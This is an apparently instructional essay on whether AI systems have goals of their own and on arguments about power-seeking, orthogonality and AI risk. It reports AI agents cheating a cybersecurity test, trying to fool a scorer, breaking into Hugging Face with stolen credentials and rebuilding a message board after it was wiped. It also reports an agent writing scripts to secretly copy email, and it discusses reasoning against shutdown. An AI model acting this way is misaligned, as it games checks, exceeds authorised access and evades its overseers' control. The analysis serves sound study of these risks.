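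Popa argues that an organism's goals come from nature and nurture, while designers set a program's goals for a purpose. But parents, unlike evolution, also have purposes. A couple might raise their daughter to be a violinist because they want one in the family, and at thirty she might play out of conviction. So a goal can be a person's own even if someone else intended it. The goal seems to be hers because she met people with other ideas, could have stopped playing, and thought it over with a mind that her parents hadn't designed.

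A developer can adjust a model repeatedly until it reliably pursues a goal and also says, on reflection, that it is glad to. The model might then pass Frankfurt's test, which requires endorsing one's own desires, but the developer would have produced the endorsement along with the goal. Frankfurt thought it didn't matter how people came to endorse their desires. Fischer and Ravizza thought history did matter, because someone whose brain a scientist has secretly rewired hasn't made the new decision-making mechanism their own. Their view seems better suited to AI, where one company may control both a system's goals and whether it endorses them.

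Training can also produce goals that no designer wanted. For example, OpenAI presumably didn't want GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat in METR's tests. Cases like this weaken Popa's claim that people set the system's highest goals. But a goal that nobody intended isn't necessarily the system's own, just as the unwilling addict's craving isn't the addict's own even though nobody planned it.

Ownership may also come in degrees. Wheeler describes three measures from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden:

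- How far has the agent's own experience shaped the mechanisms that guide it? Copies of a model that start every session in the same state have little experience that is theirs alone. An agent that keeps its memories for months has more.
- How far did those mechanisms arise by themselves, without an outside design? In a well-known simulation of a flock of birds, each bird follows three simple rules about its neighbours, and the flock forms without anyone directing it. Much of what a language model learns also emerges without anyone specifying it, although people choose the training data and the scoring.
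- How far can the agent examine and change the mechanisms? An agent that can edit its standing instructions can do this a little, and one that could direct its own training could do it much more.

Wheeler thinks these measures are incomplete because a fully autonomous agent would also have to form its own plan for its life and revise it in light of experience. He adds that this may require a self, and perhaps consciousness, in which case nobody yet knows how to test for full autonomy.

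The philosopher Pär Segerdahl (2022) suspects that people in this debate are trying to project the right human self-image onto future AI, and questions whether that is sensible. It may not be sensible for judging danger, since a system could choose its own projects and resist correction without fitting any account philosophers wrote with people in mind.

The remaining difference between designed and human goals is mostly who can change them. If the violinist gives up music, her parents can argue with her, but they can't restore her enthusiasm overnight. If a model starts to reject its goal, its developer can retrain it without its agreement or even its knowledge. A system that could prevent its own retraining would be more like the violinist in this respect, and its developer would have lost a way to correct it.

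## Working out what ends an autonomous system would pursue

How dangerous a system is usually depends more on what goals it pursues than on whether those goals count as its own. A machine that strips a country of its metal to make paperclips does the same damage whether it chose that goal itself or a person assigned it.

It can be hard to tell what a system is pursuing from what it does. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* describes an Australian man who reportedly used an AI agent this year to get into a popular Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed and cancelled another customer's reservation to move its user up the waiting list. There are at least five possible answers to what it was pursuing:

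- An end it was assigned. The user asked for a place in the class, and the agent set out to get him one.
- An instrumental goal. The agent wanted the other customer's reservation gone only because that would help to get the place.
- An end it picked up in training. If training had rewarded agents for finishing tasks by any means, this one might have been pursuing a completed booking and ignoring everything else its user cared about.
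- An end it chose. The agent had thought about its goals and adopted one of its own, such as beating booking systems.
- No stable end. The agent stumbled into the hack, and on another run it might have reported that the class was full.

Each answer predicts something different about what the agent would do if conditions changed.

| Answer | Behaviour that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Assigned end | It stops when the job is done and changes course when the user changes the request. |
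| Instrumental goal | It drops the goal once it stops being useful or an easier route appears. |
| End picked up in training | It pursues the same thing under many different instructions, even when that defeats the instructions. |
| Chosen end | It gives up an assigned or trained goal for reasons it can state, and keeps to the new one when doing so is costly. |
| No stable end | Identical runs turn out differently, and no goal predicts the results. |

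The answers can be true together, since an agent with any end will normally have instrumental goals too. An assigned end and one picked up in training are often the hardest to tell apart, because developers train systems in conditions where the two produce the same behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues showed this by training an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. Throughout training the agent appeared to be pursuing the coin, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

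### What Bostrom's two theses claim

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* presents two theses about the ends of intelligent systems. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The few exceptions include an agent whose final goal is to be stupid, which wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Critics have objected that the thesis holds only in some senses of "intelligence".

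Orthogonality is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. If it is true, we can't infer that a machine will be kind, or will lose interest in making paperclips, just because it is very intelligent. But orthogonality doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely or that the machine's goal will probably be bad, so a warning that AI will be hostile needs other evidence. How likely a goal is depends on what the machine's developers want and how well their training works.

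Bostrom thought people could still predict some of what a superintelligence would pursue. Its designers might be skilled enough to give it the goal they intended, or it might inherit goals from a human brain that somebody had copied. Failing both, people could look for goals that are useful for almost any purpose. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's examples are:

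- staying in existence;
- keeping one's present final goals, although philosophers dispute whether a rational agent would always do so;
- becoming better at thinking;
- improving one's technology;
- acquiring resources.

The thesis makes a claim about what is useful to a system and a prediction about how the system will behave, and the prediction needs more support. Staying in existence is useful to a paperclip maker because there may be nobody else who cares about paperclips. It is much less useful to an agent with a thousand copies that will finish the job without it.

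### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) states part of the convergence thesis mathematically. In its model, an agent moves between states of the world, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. The paper is about which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

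Suppose a household robot has to make this choice:

| First choice | Where the robot can end up |
|---|---|
| accept shutdown | off |
| stay on | kitchen, library or garden |

A robot can end up switched off or in one of three rooms, and its reward depends only on which of these happens. The four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, which gives 24 possible orders. Being switched off has the highest reward in 6 of them, so the robot should accept shutdown. In the other 18, one of the rooms has the highest reward, so the robot should stay on. Staying on is therefore best under three-quarters of the reward functions, even though none of them rewards survival itself.

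The proof of the general result swaps the rewards assigned to different outcomes. If a reward function makes "off" the best outcome, swapping the rewards for "off" and the kitchen produces a function under which the robot should stay on and go to the kitchen. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has its own counterpart that favours staying on. Those that rank the library or garden highest favour staying on both before and after the swap, so at least half of the reward functions favour staying on. The same reasoning works whenever one action leads to a set of outcomes that contains a copy of everything the other action leads to. For shutdown, the result also requires an agent that cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present.

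In the paper, "power" means roughly the average, over many reward functions, of the best an agent could do from its current state. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a robot that is off gets 1/2 on average. A robot that is still on can pick the best of three rooms, so it averages 3/4 and has more power in this sense, even if it only ever sits in a library.

The count depends on how the outcomes are divided up. If being off in the kitchen, the library, the garden, the hall and the cupboard counted as five outcomes, five of the eight would involve being off, and most reward functions would favour shutdown. A defender of the theorem can reply that a robot that stays on could still switch itself off later in any of those rooms, so staying on keeps all eight outcomes available. This reply is good when the robot can do that, so the theorem applies to a real system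 only if the system's options have been described correctly.

A larger problem is that a result about most reward functions may not hold for most AI systems. Developers choose reward functions that produce useful behaviour rather than picking them at random, and they can penalise a robot for resisting shutdown. A trained system also isn't optimal and, like the coin agent, may not pursue what its rewards were meant to encourage. Turner has since warned against using optimal policies to predict what training will produce.

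### The steps that critics dispute

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires might be random, but disputes how much follows from this. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he uses decision theory to work out how a superintelligent agent with such desires would choose. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and make choices that allow more choices later. He doesn't find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

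If an agent has random desires, faces a single choice between seizing a factory and leaving it alone, and knows exactly what will follow from each, it is as likely to prefer one result as the other. Owning a factory may well give it more choices later, which would make seizing it more likely, but somebody has to establish this for each kind of resource. The tendency to favour options that leave more choices open can also be slight. In the robot's case the odds were three to one, but if one branch led to 11 outcomes and the other to 10, only 52% of random reward functions would favour the larger branch. Gallow concludes that these tendencies support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

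In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third outcome would be a catastrophe, and the theorems don't establish that it will happen. Most people could achieve more of their goals with an extra million dollars, but very few rob banks, because robbery is risky and conflicts with other things they care about.

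The bank robbery comparison is less reassuring for a very capable agent. If robbery were easy and certain to succeed, risk would deter nobody, and only people's other values would stop them. The argument was supposed to settle whether an AI would have such values. Still, Thorstad is right that this question needs an argument, and that a theorem about keeping options open doesn't provide one.

Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic. *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But he doubts that this helps anyone predict behaviour, because people often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, an agent might be able to take control of either a shipping company or a biology laboratory. Neither would give it all the options that the other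 would, so which is more useful depends on the agent's final goal.

Tarsney adds that the problem shrinks for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that controlled everything could run both the company and the laboratory, so its options would include everyone else's. Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about the systems people fear in takeover scenarios, and much less informative about a coding agent doing ordinary work. Someone who thinks no system will come close to having that much power can accept all of the mathematics and still not be worried.

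### Agents with no task

One way to look for ends that nobody assigned is to run agents without a task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each. Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the agent wrote a private note that became its input for the next. The agent could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly.

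| What the agents did | Runs |
|---|---|
| planned and carried out projects | 7 |
| ran experiments on their own thinking | 4 |
| developed philosophical theories about their own nature | 7 |

One o3 agent began with ant colonies, invented an algorithm in which simulated ants leave warning scents, and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it read the code and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its notes first instead, and described its failed prediction as an "exciting discovery".

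The habits varied by model. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs produced projects, and all the Claude Opus 4.1 runs turned to the agent's own nature. Szeider ran the models at settings that allow little randomness in word choice, so this consistency is weaker evidence that they have stable ends. Grok 4 still did something different each time, even though it had one of the least random settings.

The study is weak evidence that the agents chose ends of their own. Their instructions described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them to find things to explore, so exploring was arguably an assignment. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and the models' design. To show that an agent had adopted a project as its own, somebody would have to offer it an attractive alternative or attach a penalty to the project, and see whether it carried on. We also can't infer much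 from the lack of power-seeking, because the agents had no money, computers or internet access to acquire. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

If a system pursues the wrong goal, its mistakes should have a pattern. If it has no stable end, they should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to measure how models fail. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

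error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. If the right answer to a question is A, a model that answers B all 30 times has bias but no variance. A model that sometimes answers A and at other times B, C or D has a lot of variance. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when all the error comes from bias, to 1, when it all comes from variance.

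They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more scattered their errors were. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, long attempts were more incoherent than short ones, although about as accurate.

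Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, a trend Hägele and colleagues describe as noisy. In a simpler experiment, they trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a curve. As the models grew, variance came to make up most of the error.

They conclude that future AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In one of their examples, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and gave a different response on nearly every attempt, which is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to stay on. But these are only written responses, and a model could write many different things about shutdown and still behave the same way whenever it was actually being shut down.

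The measure has limits as a test for goals. Incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Stronger model | 2 | 8 | 10 | 80% |

The stronger model in this invented example is better in both respects, yet it counts as more incoherent. Consistent error also doesn't have to come from a goal. A model that always gets the same chemistry question wrong probably has a false belief about chemistry. And an agent with one fixed aim may try a different method on every run, so its behavior would look scattered to anyone who recorded only the results.

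Random mistakes also matter less when many attempts are combined. The researchers found that averaging several answers reduced incoherence, and so did letting the models reason more. If a company runs hundreds of agents that check each other's work, their random mistakes may cancel out while a shared bias remains.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) also tested whether agents keep an assigned end over a long run. Agents were given a goal in a simulated stock market and then exposed to competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Every model drifted to some extent, and drift was correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the record. An agent that drifts this way is acting on something like habit, rather than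 choosing a new end.

### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a much larger case, and outsiders have studied the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 that joined the attack. An unreleased research model ran roughly 95% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. METR bases its claims about what an agent "wanted" on the agent's private reasoning and actions.

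OpenAI had assigned each agent a program to break into. The agent had to use one particular flaw in the program and bring back a piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that, contrary to their intent, 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task. If they had wanted only the flag, they could have stopped there. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed that a scorer would read the records of their work and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent the next few days trying to understand and fool this scorer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

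The attackers were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of other attempts at the test, or even part of the scorer. METR had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
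| shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason was understanding the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough because METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully and considers these two reasons hard to tell apart. METR also did the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the attackers, and found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about.

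Helping other agents played a larger role than the last row suggests. Many experiments could work only if an agent risked failing its own task. In one, agents tried to bring down the program they were supposed to break into, to see whether a modified version would replace it. Agents close to the end of their budgets often volunteered. One that still had a large budget hesitated, then wrote that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was rational. Other agents put their own task first. The agent that invented a trap for collecting information about the scorer removed its own trap minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit.

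The agents also knew they had gone beyond their task. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server". Another called the attack malicious and did not take part. A third decided not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using stolen credentials. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in.

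### The five answers applied to the incident

| Answer | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned end | The agents worked on the test they had been given. | They knew that the instructions ruled out their methods. |
| Instrumental goals | They sought passwords and scorer details in order to pass. | Some had no clear idea how the attack would help. |
| Ends picked up in training | They put passing above following the rules, and helped agents nobody had asked them to help. | METR didn't study their training. |
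| Chosen ends | At least one refused on ethical grounds. | METR describes no shift to a project unrelated to the test. |
| No stable ends | They chased false patterns and sometimes undid each other's work. | Hundreds of them worked on fooling the same scorer for days. |

Most of the attack looks instrumental. The agents valued access to Hugging Face for what it might tell them about the scorer. The agent that had organised much of the earlier work on fooling the scorer seems to have lost interest in the attack when its helpers found no connection to the test, although its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. The attack is also a real example of agents acquiring resources and access because they were useful for something else, as Bostrom predicted. His prediction of self-preservation fits the agents' behaviour less well. Many gave up their own runs when that served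 the group, as one would expect of agents whose colleagues can carry on without them.

It is less clear what end all this served. If the agents were assigned to break into a program through a particular flaw, they had abandoned that end, since faking a success doesn't achieve it. They were pursuing a passing score. That end most likely came from training, which rewards agents for scores, and their willingness to help other agents may have come from training too. One researcher noted that agents had learned in training to collaborate in some cases. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* goes further and says that training had reinforced the hacking and coordination, which led the agents to rebuild their message board after OpenAI wiped it. This explanation is plausible, but METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose.

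Incoherence explains some details of the attack better than it explains the attack as a whole. The agents confidently predicted when their computers would reset and were wrong, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. These look like the scattered mistakes that Hägele and colleagues measured. But the agents' records often ran to millions of tokens, and most agents kept returning to the scorer throughout, so their goal was fairly steady even though their methods were erratic.

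### Whether the machines had a will of their own

Experts told Reuters that the escapes by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta didn't show machines developing their own will, according to a summary by Kagi News (2026). One of them, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, was concerned that autonomous systems could find unexpected ways to pursue assigned goals. The computer scientist John Thickstun similarly told Anadolu that an AI in such cases successfully pursues the objective it was given, but in a way its operator didn't intend. OpenAI called the agents' actions a "byproduct" of trying to solve the tests, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

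The experts' position is well supported if "their own will" means ends that the agents chose, because METR's report contains little evidence that agents reconsidered the test and decided to care about something else. Their position is weaker if the phrase covers any end that differs from the one people assigned. Faking a result is not an unexpected way to do the assigned job, just as stealing an exam paper is not an unexpected way to learn history. OpenAI has an interest in describing this behavior as a byproduct rather than a goal, because a byproduct sounds easier to fix.

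Social Europe proposes testing for real agency by asking whether a system can refuse a task on the basis of its own values or interests. It argues that the agents had no goals of their own and broke out to serve an assigned goal more perfectly, but it notes that a minority refused to take part. Those refusals are a problem for the argument. If they came from the agents' own values, a few agents passed the test. If they came from safety training, refusal alone can't show that a system's values are its own, so the test is incomplete.

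None of this settles how dangerous the behaviour was. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hindustan Times, describes the incident as a "significant loss of control", and one of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot. Both views are compatible with Hurel's, because people can lose control of agents that have no will of their own. The intruders were only trying to pass a test, but that did not make Hugging Face's systems any safer.

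A later case shows that even the developer can be unsure of such explanations. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent had just lost its earlier context, and it never ran the scripts. OpenAI suspects a side effect of training models to resist hidden instructions from outsiders, but says it isn't sure. The model may have picked up an end in training, or it may have been confused on this one occasion, and a single incident in which the scripts never ran can't show which.

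One behaviour can fit several answers because different ends recommend the same action in the same circumstances. While the agents believed in a strict scorer, studying it made sense for an agent that wanted to pass, for one that wanted to help its colleagues and for one that wanted access to as many systems as possible. Testers would have to change the circumstances:

- Tell the agents truthfully that nobody will check how they got the flag. An agent that wants a passing score should submit the flag and stop. One that cares about the assigned task should keep looking for the intended flaw or report that there isn't one.
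- Tell an agent that it has already passed. If it goes on attacking other systems, it must be after something else, such as helping the others.
- Repeat the same situation many times. If the agent attacks on some runs and reports the problem on others, a stable end becomes less likely.
- Train two copies of a model differently, rewarding only one of them for passing by any means, and compare what they do with an impossible task.

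Nobody can currently run these tests on the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to research. Testers could try most of the tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the remaining agents and is publicly available, but its safeguards against hacking would have to be off, as they were in July.

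## Checking that an argument keeps its words in one sense

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were autonomous in that they worked for days without anyone approving their steps. Someone who concludes from this that they had goals of their own has switched to another sense of "autonomous". Philosophers call this equivocation. An argument equivocates when it uses one word in two senses, so its premises don't connect. This is easy to miss because the sentences still seem to fit together.

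A reader can check for equivocation by substitution:

1. Write out the premises and the conclusion as full sentences.
2. Ask what evidence supports each premise, and replace each key word with the sense that this evidence supports.
3. Read the sentences again without the original words and see whether the conclusion still follows.
4. If it doesn't, look for evidence that supports every premise in the same sense, or add a premise that links the two senses and look for evidence for that.

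The terms in the conclusion need checking as well as those in the premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds unclear terms on both sides of the debate. For example, a 2023 article by Bengio seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. If "existential" means that humanity dies out, as the paper proposes, then a disaster that killed a tenth of all people would be catastrophic but not existential, and evidence that AI could cause such a disaster wouldn't show that it could cause extinction.

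### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, made this kind of check on the word "intelligence". They reduced the argument that AI could end humanity to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control. They call this the singularity claim.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. This is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

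Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is plausible for a machine that has the full range of human mental abilities, which they call general intelligence, and has more of each. Orthogonality is plausible for skill at finding means to a given goal, which they call instrumental intelligence. With these meanings filled in, the premises are that an AI with superhuman general intelligence would escape control, and that any level of instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. Together, these premises don't imply anything about the goals of the AI that escapes.

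They then tried using one sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons, and a superintelligence should be able to do the same. If both are about skill at finding means to a goal, the singularity claim becomes doubtful. A chess program has much of this skill but isn't a threat to anyone, because it has no information about anything beyond the board.

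To become dangerous, such a program would have to take a wider view and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could work this out couldn't also work out that some things matter more than winning. They think drawing a line between the two thoughts "seems to be arbitrary". A system that is very good at finding means to its goals could still do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, so they don't conclude that AI is safe.

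### Whether skill at means is enough

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that skill at choosing means to a goal is enough for both premises. A superintelligent program that wants only to win at Go could consider any thought that a person can, without having to accept it or act on it. For example, the program would be right to reject the claim that keeping promises is better than breaking them if "better" means "wins more games of Go". If "better" means "causes less suffering", the program could accept the claim and carry on as before, because it doesn't care about suffering.

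Dung similarly points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis is about what a system wants and doesn't restrict what it knows, so a superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and still want only paperclips.

In the online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, one reader offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample. AIXI-tl is a version of AIXI, the theoretical agent in Leike and Hutter's proof, and would need more computing power than our universe could supply. AIXI-tl would be superintelligent and would never change its goal. The reply was that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, as Müller and Cannon had noted. That is true, but it seems to support the objection, because it means that a system could be superintelligent without reflecting on its goals.

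Häggström's reply succeeds on the main point. Suppose "intelligence" means skill at finding ways to achieve goals in the world at large, including skill at predicting people and answering questions about ethics. A system with enough of this skill could escape human control and also have a terrible goal. Müller and Cannon are still right that a chess program's kind of skill isn't enough to escape control. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to specify this broad skill, and a machine's success at one game is poor evidence of it.

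Häggström concedes that the argument would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent will act on them. A paperclip maximiser that became intelligent enough would then give up paperclips, though people would be safe only if morality favoured their survival.

Dung thinks this is less reassuring than it seems. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an action wrong without being moved to avoid it, but they mean this as a condition for what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, they would conclude only that its judgement had not been sincere.

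"Risk" can also change its meaning. Häggström reads the conclusion as a probability above zero, which holds unless we are certain that orthogonality is false. Most people who warn about AI mean something much stronger, including Häggström, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at around 10%. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises a similar switch, in which people defend the claim that hostile AI is possible in theory and then rely on a stronger claim that makes it seem likely. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely connected to learning to understand the world in general. If he is right, capable systems would tend to have better goals, even though any goal would still be possible.

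### From "more capable" to "more autonomous"

Test scores alone don't show that AI systems will become more autonomous in either sense of the word, though people often assume that they will because they are becoming more capable. When each term is replaced with its definition, the assumption is that systems will act with less human approval, or will pursue more goals, because they are getting better at cognitive tasks.

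A design from Yoshua Bengio's research group shows how an AI might have a lot of ability but little agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ways a system can act on the world) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and propose a "Scientist AI" with a lot of intelligence, very few affordances and no goals. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use these theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. For example, it might estimate a 30% probability that a new drug damages the liver, after averaging over all the theories that fit the evidence.

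A system that only makes predictions might still learn to influence the world. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run on the bank. If developers rewarded a model whenever its published forecasts came true, it could learn to make forecasts that fulfil themselves.

To avoid this, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would train the model on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its predictions. The data would also distinguish "somebody wrote that X" from "X is true". The model should then learn to explain why people lie or seek power, without learning to imitate them. They prove a limit on how likely training is to go wrong:

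probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all the predictors that training could start from are sorted into groups with similar training scores, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Those figures are invented, because nobody has measured R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, but they haven't yet specified a complete method for labelling the data, and their result doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. Scientist AI is therefore a good reason to distinguish capability from goal-directedness, but much weaker evidence that anybody can build a highly capable system without goals.

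Even a successful Scientist AI could become part of an agent. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and have another program carry out the answers. The model itself would be no more capable, so the extra autonomy would come entirely from the setup around it.

Inferring autonomy from capability therefore requires the premise that people will give capable systems more freedom. Genewein and colleagues accept that capability could in theory exist without agency, but they see economic pressure to reduce human oversight as a strong push towards autonomy. That is plausible, and it fits the finding that experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically more often than new ones. But companies and governments could decide to keep human oversight, so autonomy doesn't follow from capability alone.

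The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* he defines AGI by high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and he considers the combination highly risky. Here is a rough attempt to place some systems on his three scales:

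| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | low | low | high |
| Self-driving taxi | high | low | high, at driving |
| Scientist AI, as proposed | low | high | high |
| Unattended office agent that takes any job and botches most | high | high | low |
| AGI, as Aguirre defines it | high | high | high |

AGI is autonomous by Aguirre's definition. Genewein and colleagues define AGI by performance alone, so Scientist AI could qualify under their definition but not under his. Someone who combined a forecast of when AI will reach median human performance with the claim that "AGI is autonomous" would be using "AGI" in two senses, and the forecast would not show when AI will become autonomous.

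### From "works unsupervised" to "has ends of its own"

A system can act independently without having any goals. Suppose a government connects a Scientist AI to a website, where it publishes a flood forecast every hour for ten years without anyone checking. It works unsupervised but isn't trying to bring about any outcome.

Substitution shows where the inference about the Hugging Face agents breaks down:

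1. The agents worked for days without human approval.
2. Anything that governs itself has ends of its own.
3. So the agents had ends of their own.

The conclusion follows only if working without approval is enough for self-government, and the flood forecaster is a counterexample to that. A long unsupervised run can still produce evidence about an agent's ends, because it gives the agent more chances to depart from its instructions. The evidence is what the agent does with those chances, so a month of doing exactly as it was told would count against its having other ends.

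"Ends of its own" is as ambiguous as "their own will" in the experts' comments on the attack, so it needs the same treatment.

### From "more intelligent" to "more powerful"

Introductions to AI risk often argue that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent, so an AI more intelligent than humans would dominate humans. Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputes this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is far more powerful than Alice, mostly because of what other people discovered and passed on.

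In Grace's example, the intelligence that gave humans their power belongs to many people over many generations. The evidence that AI will be "more intelligent" usually comes from comparing a model with individuals. When these two meanings are substituted into the argument, the conclusion that AI will dominate humanity doesn't follow, because the premises are only that humanity's shared knowledge lets it dominate other animals and that AI will beat individual humans at cognitive tasks.

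The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and point out that modern humans have far more of it than their ancestors, despite having much the same biology. They expect AI to keep getting more capable, but they think people can keep it from gaining dangerous amounts of power, for example by restricting what it can access. They also think people can use AI to increase their own power.

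One reply to Grace is that AI, unlike Alice, starts with much of the knowledge behind Bob's power, because models train on a large part of what people have written. The reply is weaker on the other sources of Bob's power. He can order a drink because shops accept his money and courts protect his property. An AI would have to get people to give it that kind of standing, or obtain things by theft or deception.

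One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people who rely on AI for their power may lose it to the AI. Aguirre argues this in his essay "Control Inversion", writing in the subtitle that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". Whether he is right depends on how far people can check the AI's work and manage without its help.

Persuasion is one way skill could lead to power, because an AI that can persuade powerful people doesn't need to be powerful itself. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In Hackenburg and colleagues' charity experiment, the AI raised donations by about three times as much as professional canvassers did. This counts somewhat against the prediction, but each person was giving up only part of a £1 bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor were also thinking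 particularly of teams of humans, which the experiment didn't test.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from scenarios in which AI systems become "extremely powerful", rather than from intelligence. This makes the argument clearer, but it needs evidence about what AI systems will have access to and who will oppose them, which intelligence tests can't provide.

### Danger without general superiority

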